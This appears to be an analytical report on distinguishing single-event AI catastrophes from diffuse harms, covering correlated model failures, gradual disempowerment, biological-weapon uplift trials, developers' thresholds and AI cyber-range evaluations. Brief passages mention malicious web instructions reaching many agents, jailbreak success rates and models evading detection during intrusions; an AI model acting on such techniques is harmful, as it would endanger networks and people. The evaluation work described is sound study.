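With *r* = 0.0001, the standard deviation in the example is about 318, ten times what it would be if failures were independent. With *r* = 0.01, it is about 3,160, more than three times the expected number of failures. An analyst who studied a few hundred deployments would probably never detect a correlation of 0.0001, but it matters here because the formula multiplies it by nearly a million.

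Good failure records can be misleading. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, and each copy's yearly risk of failure is 0.0009 from local faults and 0.0001 from a defect they all share. The records will show about 900 failures a year, with little variation, and an analyst could reasonably conclude that the system is stable. But a tenth of the expected failures come from the shared defect, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of making every copy fail at once, and the records will almost certainly not include such an event.

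A defect shared by every copy of a model doesn't produce a single catastrophe unless something triggers it in many copies at the same time. If a model gets the dose of a rare drug wrong, every copy has the same fault, but the patients who need the drug arrive on different days. Doctors may notice after a few cases, and the developer can then correct every copy at once. The greater danger is an event that reaches many copies before anyone can react, such as a faulty update or a malicious instruction on a website that many agents read.

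### The Frontier Model Forum's four features

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks for which a company's special framework is most valuable. One of them, *heightened marginal risk*, helps to decide whether a developer should answer for a risk. But it matches none of the five tests, because it concerns how much harm the model adds, not how the harm happens. A model that doubled email fraud would have a high marginal risk, but the fraud would still be diffuse.

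*Severity and scale* is closest to the test of concentration, but it does not require a single incident. Thirty million frauds of $1,000 each would reach the Forum's figure of tens of billions of dollars. *Credibility* means that a path to extreme harm is believable, even if it is unlikely. This is loosely related to the test of warning, since smaller failures are one kind of evidence that a path exists. The Forum says developers have limited evidence of this kind and must avoid "becoming overly speculative".

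*Velocity and irreversibility* combines the tests of speed, reversibility and warning. The Forum describes impacts that "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered", usually without adequate warning signs. Because of the word "or", a slow harm can qualify if it is permanent. Correlation is not among the four features, although the Forum's description of cyber threats mentions attacks that affect several critical systems at once.

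A harm could therefore have all four features and still be diffuse. This matters little for the risks that companies already cover, since weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents can all cause catastrophic harm in a single incident. But the Forum also recommends using the features to judge newly identified risks, and a company that relied on them alone could include a slow, permanent social change in a framework designed for emergencies.

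### Doubtful cases

The table applies the five tests to cases that are harder to classify. The answers are judgments about typical versions of each case, and unusual versions could get different answers.

| Candidate | One incident? | Faster than the response? | Reversible? | Warning from smaller failures? | Correlated? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect shared by one widely used model | Only with a shared trigger | Yes, with a shared trigger | Usually | Often, if scattered cases come first | Yes | Discrete with a shared trigger, otherwise diffuse |
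| Market crash driven by similar agents | Yes | Yes, unless trading halts automatically | Prices often, failed firms rarely | Some, from smaller crashes | Yes | Discrete if the damage lasts |
| Advice to military commanders | Yes, if it leads to an attack | Possibly | No | Some, from exercises and false alarms | If several commands use similar models | Discrete |
| Mass manipulation | Rarely | Usually not | Partly | Weak, because causes are hard to separate | Often | Diffuse, with exceptions |
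| Automated AI research | No | Reduces the time for other responses | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows | Can spread one flaw to many models | Neither, but raises other risks |

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a market crash in which trading systems react to one another so quickly that they amplify each other's moves. Something similar happened with much simpler programs on 6 May 2010, when American share indices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as fast. Such a drop is a single event, but it does limited lasting damage. A crash that bankrupted banks would do more. California's definition would exclude the fall in share prices in both cases.

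A model that advises commanders causes harm only when someone acts on its advice. But commanders may have to decide within minutes, and an attack cannot be undone. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Near misses like this count as warnings under the test, but secrecy kept this one from the public for years. An officer would have had less reason to doubt the alarm if a model trained on the same faulty data had confirmed it. If opposing armies relied on similar models, both could also misread the same event.

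Manipulation usually works through many messages over a long time, and researchers struggle to separate its effects from everything else that shapes opinion. But one forged message can cause a single large incident, such as a bank run. The bank run then counts as a single event, while the wider campaign remains a diffuse harm.

Unlike the other four, automated AI research is not itself a harm, so it is better treated as a capability threshold than listed as a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum puts it under advanced autonomous behaviour and says that systems which rapidly improve themselves could leave less time to address other risks. In Christiano's terms, it could raise both ρ, by producing systems that can do more damage with one decision, and *k*, by letting them make more decisions before people catch up.

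### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh objects to the division. She writes about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, which is far beyond California's threshold of 50 people. She says that most writers on the subject picture one moment of disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses "catastrophe" to mean a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and proposes an *accumulative* one alongside it, in which smaller disruptions build up and reinforce each other, society becomes less able to recover, and eventually a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

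She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have made public debate almost impossible, nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and constant surveillance has destroyed much of the trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, disinformation hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

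This scenario supports one part of her hypothesis well, that earlier erosion can turn a terrible event into an unrecoverable one. It doesn't show that a modest shock would be enough, because a blackout across three continents would count as a catastrophe under almost any severity threshold. Vredenburgh's comparison with financial crises is better evidence that a small shock can be enough. Losses on risky American mortgages in 2007 were small compared with the world's financial markets, yet they helped start a global crisis. But the world economy recovered, so the comparison supports accumulative catastrophe more than accumulative extinction.

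Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. But societies absorbed the pandemic without collapsing, so it is as much an example of resilience as of fragility. The second is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity a strength, because it is closer to reality, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. She acknowledges that researchers still need methods for telling when disruptions are approaching a dangerous level. Without such methods, her hypothesis will be difficult to test.

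*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe with no triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems do most of the work, companies no longer need workers, and governments no longer need people's taxes or their service as soldiers and officials. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Economic growth could hide the change for a long time. In the worst case, people would lose the power to secure even land, energy and food.

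Kulveit and colleagues argue that diffuse harm can be hard to stop even when people notice it, because a remedy in one area can make things worse in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that gain from automation can meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Christiano makes a related point about his low-stakes setting, in which no single decision does much damage. Conditions can still get worse through thousands of small steps that people do not understand, and retraining only helps if someone can recognise what needs correcting.

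Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both accounts sociologically thin. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse and that their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people who lose jobs or rights form movements and demand new laws, which can slow or reverse a trend. The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But those reasons apply mainly to a late stage, when people have already lost most of their economic power and automated police can suppress protest. Jedlička's objection is stronger for the years before that, while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Still, he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden upheaval, so a gradual process might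 produce a discrete crisis before the technology does.

The accumulative argument rules out a strict difference in kind between a single catastrophe and a diffuse harm. Li and colleagues say that incidents and long patterns of use are "not mutually exclusive categories", since a pattern can contain incidents and can contribute to a later catastrophe. Vredenburgh adds that even a decisive risk can build up through many small choices, when each slightly more capable system adds a little danger. Most of the five tests also measure differences of degree. Concentration is a percentage, correlation can range from none to perfect, and a response can be slightly or far too slow.

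The distinction holds up better when it is based on how the harm comes about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as one of several pathways to catastrophe. In this pathway, generally capable AI displaces human labour, which leads to the loss of human autonomy. Controls at the start are difficult because people want capable AI, so most of the protection would have to come later, in how societies adopt the technology and meet people's needs. Help with a nerve agent is a much narrower starting point, and a developer can try to block it while keeping the model's ordinary uses available.

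One way to tell a single catastrophe from a diffuse harm is to ask how much preventing the trigger would lower the risk. Suppose a society is so fragile that any of 20 independent shocks would bring it down, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening in a year. The yearly chance of collapse is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), and preventing one of the shocks lowers it only to 62 percent. In a more resilient society, where just one of the 20 shocks is severe enough to cause collapse, the chance is 5 percent, and preventing that shock removes the danger. Rules against particular incidents therefore work well in the resilient society, but the fragile one would gain far more from restoring its resilience, which would cut its risk from 64 percent to 5 percent.

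By this test, gradual disempowerment is not a discrete catastrophe, however severe it would be, because it has no trigger to prevent. Kasirzadeh's scenario partly qualifies, because a developer can test whether a model could help attack power grids and restrict it if so. But no developer alone can measure how much trust or spare capacity a society has lost. To address this, Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced models and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system.

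## Help with chemical and biological weapons

Help with a biological weapon is the clearest example of a single-event catastrophe that a language model could contribute to. One release of a contagious agent could kill more people than the threshold for a catastrophe in any law or company policy. Nobody could recall the agent afterwards, and doctors might not recognise the first cases until it had spread widely. The Frontier Model Forum says attackers would need only limited resources to cause harm on this scale.

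A catastrophic chemical or biological attack needs very few people. Suppose a model has 500 million users and ten of them want to cause mass deaths. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of scam emails prevent most of the harm from scams, but if safeguards stop nine of the ten would-be attackers, the tenth could still cause a catastrophe. Most such people would fail anyway, for lack of materials, skill or persistence, but a developer still can't judge this danger from how the average user behaves.

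Chemical attacks have a narrower range of outcomes than biological ones. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so the toll depends on how much the attackers make and where they release it. The toll can still be high, since an industrial gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. A contagious agent multiplies in its victims and can spread from them to others. If ten people catch a disease and each case infects two others, there are about 20,000 cases after ten rounds of infection. If each case infects only 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases. The total therefore depends much more on how well the disease spreads and how quickly people respond than on how many people the attackers infect at the start.

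Some biological weapons resemble chemical ones in that they do not spread easily between people. Anthrax, for example, almost never passes from one person to another, and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. Company policies usually put chemical and biological weapons under the same threshold, although the worst contagious attack could be thousands of times deadlier than the worst chemical attack a small group could manage.

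### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one level for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons, while Google DeepMind has a single level. OpenAI's definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
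|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human intervention |
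| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The lower levels at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar, but OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so better search engines or rival models don't raise its baseline. Google DeepMind's level concerns harm, so applying it strictly would require estimating how many people will attempt an attack as well as testing the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the companies' wording into a common limit on expected harm. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support any figure.

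Several current models are at or near the lower levels. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. About two weeks later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold. Anthropic treats its recent large models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 abilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

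In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes" the CB-1 threshold. The definition gives no measure of what it means to "significantly help" someone. The model's answers were specific enough to save even experts substantial time, so Anthropic assumed that the model had crossed the threshold and applied the matching protections, including real-time conversation filters and security against theft of the model's weights. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold when the protections aren't too burdensome, because if the assumption is wrong, the developer has blocked some research questions but hasn't missed a danger.

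The CB-2 decision was harder. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

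Whether that meets the threshold depends on the wording, which had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy, the earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new version covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though a heading in its August *Risk Report* (2026) refers to an "updated threshold" on new weapons. The change seems substantial, because a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace such a specialist. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 fits the old wording much better than the new.

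Anthropic also put the later model Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of its system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind, and doubts that its method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

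MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on exercises that take many hours of human work. Automated tests would be easier to repeat with each new model, but the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, three models earlier.

### What trials with novices have found

The most direct evidence about the lower levels comes from trials in which some people have a model and others do not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial to include laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use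 the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the results are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

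The models looked more helpful on measures of partial progress. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with a model and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these users and models.

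Language models seem to help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with eight sets of biology tasks in which novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices using only the internet. A company that tested only answers to written questions could easily overestimate what novices would achieve in a laboratory.

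Most other trials ask people to write a plan, because researchers can't let them carry one out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected attack plans from 527 non-experts to evaluate an unreleased model. One group used the model from the start, another worked without it, and a third wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with its help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

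The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological weapons plans met that standard. After the developer changed the model's training and filters, a second test found no material improvement in those plans either. The model improved some practical parts of revised chemical plans, but not their science, and it made no material difference to biological plans. By the specialists' lowest average estimate, the biological plans written with the model had a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 21 percent for the radiological ones.

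Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces false alarms, but it may be too strict. A model that produced a workable first plan from scratch would not meet the requirement if it did not improve existing plans, even though a first plan is the help a beginner needs most. The estimates are also guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable in such research.

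A newer trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Twenty novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with each model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection acknowledges that a single participant could shift a group's average substantially. Because both groups used a model, even a much larger trial with this design could not show whether Beam helps people more than the internet does. It could show only whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk.

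Both groups had a median score of zero, which is reassuring about typical novices but less so about the three people who scored higher. If a few capable people among millions are enough to create the risk, the best results in a trial matter more than the middle ones, and a trial with 20 participants will rarely include anyone exceptional. The five people in Hong and colleagues' trial who completed the core tasks without a model matter for the same reason. They had a stocked laboratory and a harmless virus, so they were far from making a weapon, but their success suggests that some untrained people can learn difficult laboratory work from the internet in two months.

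### Trained users and later models

A null result in novices is weak evidence about people who already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Participants who used the models more did not do better in the cell-growing task, so longer access alone would probably not have made up for this lack of knowledge.

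Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5 included more skilled people, though in very small numbers. Anthropic asked five teams to develop a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in obtaining and producing the agent. Experts found at least one critical gap in each of the five plans. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. The chemists who used the model also found arithmetic errors, and could not tell from its tone which figures it had invented. The model was more useful to people with more expertise.

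The result closest to CB-2 came from a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

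Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but nobody did the task without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been. A similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 had more mixed results. According to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

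In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Much of the same knowledge is used in vaccine research, so the case doesn't show that anyone was building a weapon. But it is a reason to worry about trained users as well as beginners.

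The models have also changed since Hong and colleagues' trial, which used the best available in mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems. A new laboratory trial could find a larger effect or that the old obstacles remain. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. Until someone publishes such a trial, claims about how much current models help novices in the laboratory are extrapolations from older models or from written work.

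### Is information or hands-on skill the main barrier?

These trials bear on a dispute about why biological attacks are so rare. On one view, the main barrier is information. The relevant facts are scattered through a large technical literature, and a beginner doesn't know which ones matter or what to do when something goes wrong. An assistant that can explain the literature would then remove much of the difficulty. On the other view, the main barrier is *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. A student can read how to keep a culture free of contamination and still ruin many cultures.

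People on both sides can cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo. Besides making sarin, the group tried to make biological weapons. Although it had trained scientists and plenty of money, these attempts killed nobody. That failure seems to favour the second view, but analysts blame wrong technical choices and poor organisation as well as poor technique.

One finding from Hong and colleagues' trial supports the view that practical skill matters. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think them less useful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

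Other results from the trial fit the tacit-knowledge view less well. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it relies on practised technique, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. The models did worse at helping participants choose the right DNA fragments and supplies, often giving incorrect answers. Better models could correct this information without participants becoming more skilled at lab work, so the low success rate in 2025 is weak evidence that practical skill will keep holding novices back.

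A model adds risk only if it removes a barrier that attackers still face. Suppose an attack requires both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and a model improves only the planning. If 10 percent of would-be attackers could already produce a sound plan, a perfect planning assistant could raise their overall success rate up to tenfold. If 90 percent could already do so, the assistant could raise the rate by only about a ninth. The tacit-knowledge view therefore implies a small marginal risk from novices when planning is already easy, but not when planning and practical skill are both scarce.

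If information is the main barrier, filters that block dangerous answers protect against much of the risk, and a freely downloadable model without them is a serious problem. If skill is the main barrier, the added risk comes mostly from people who already have it, such as a trained biologist who lacks one speciality. In that case, controls on materials and laboratories do more to stop novices, while checks on who uses the most capable models do more to stop experts. Skill may become less of a barrier if instruction improves or automated laboratories take over the manual work, so a developer who relied on that barrier would have to keep testing.

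The evidence suggests that both barriers matter, and Anthropic's current arrangement addresses both. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Neither measure helps if someone steals the weights. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it thought that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities. Such a state would probably also have its own trained scientists and laboratories.

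## Cyberattacks on essential systems

Unlike biological attacks, which are rare, cyberattacks happen every day, and most do limited damage. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. Many victims don't report the crime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide costs are about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, including spending on cyber defence. Another catastrophe the size of NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, would add only 2 percent to a $500 billion annual total.

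Deaths follow a similar pattern. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the public insurance for older people. The total is close to California's threshold of 50 people, but it comes from many separate attacks, and nobody can say which patients would otherwise have lived.

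A model that increased ordinary cybercrime by 10% would add about $50 billion a year to these losses without causing a catastrophe. Whether a model could also help cause one depends on why a few attacks are so much larger than the rest.

### How an intrusion becomes a catastrophe

Breaking into one network rarely does a billion dollars of damage unless many other organisations depend on it. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large share of American hospitals and pharmacies. They got in through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth, which owns the company, paid a $22 million ransom and estimated that the attack cost it about $3 billion that year.

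Shared software creates the same kind of dependency. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The spies broke further into the networks of only about a hundred companies and a few government agencies, because they wanted information. NotPetya also arrived through a software update, but it destroyed its victims' data. The harm therefore depends heavily on what the attackers want, as well as how many networks they can reach.

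NotPetya copied itself from computer to computer without further instructions. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one becomes a million in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and few organisations can install a security update that quickly. Self-spreading programs usually carry a fixed set of methods and stop where those methods fail. An AI agent could look for a different weakness in each network, so it might not need a flaw that all the victims share. But if the agent relies on a model running on the developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy at once by closing the account. Attackers who download a model avoid that problem, but they have to find the computing power to run it.

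An attack becomes deadly when it interrupts a service that people cannot do without. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but they caused much less harm than they might have because engineers could go to the substations and switch the power back on by hand. Similar fallbacks matter wherever old equipment is hard to protect. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that energy companies still run many systems that were not designed to connect to the internet.

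The length of the recovery can matter as much as the number of victims. Suppose an attack stops work at 2,000 companies and each loses $100,000 a day. The total loss is $200 million if good backups let them recover in one day, but $1 billion if recovery takes five. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after an attack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, including losses at thousands of suppliers and dealers. Physical damage would take longer to repair, since a large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace.

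### What models can do in simulated attacks

Most tests of AI models measure the break-in and provide much less evidence about these other conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed results. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

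No model completed all 32 steps before 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

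The later Mythos version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system, so it is the closest of these tests to an attack with physical consequences. The earlier version failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

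AISI also tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend, partly because its tests have become too easy. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

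### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

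The cost is perhaps as important as the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. If 1 percent of them worked against real companies, the attacker would get into about 60 networks. The 1 percent is an illustration, because AISI did not test the models on real companies' networks.

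The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. The Last Ones was even easier, with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

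A human security team might greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each of 32 steps carries a 5 percent chance that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. An attacker who would otherwise always succeed would then complete all 32 only 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). Neither range can measure the chance of detection at each step, and a model that learned to work quietly could lower it.

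AISI nevertheless describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This makes sense as a claim about the models' abilities, since more computing time, better tools or a human partner could improve their performance. It doesn't establish a minimum success rate against real targets, whose defences would also be different. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

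### The thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

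Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, which a model crosses when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold depends on harm as well as ability, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing it, as Anterola and colleagues point out. They also found no cyber threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. An earlier version had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided.

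OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The label describes Astra's ability and does not imply that the model had caused, or was likely to cause, what OpenAI calls severe harm.

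Outside tests broadly support the designation. AISI's success with Zero Energy resembles the second part of the Critical definition, but it took place in a simulation. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, used real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's success rate on challenges rated Hard was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. Astra's success rate on Medium challenges was lower, at 30 percent, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

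OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model rated High before its release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal the model or it could act on its own. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then restricted its use. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers could use the full abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

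In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't measure how well the whole system would hold up against a determined attacker.

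### Attack and defence

The same abilities can help people repair their systems. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for security flaws in a test copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model the source code and full access to their network, and a software company that fixes a flaw can protect all its customers at once.

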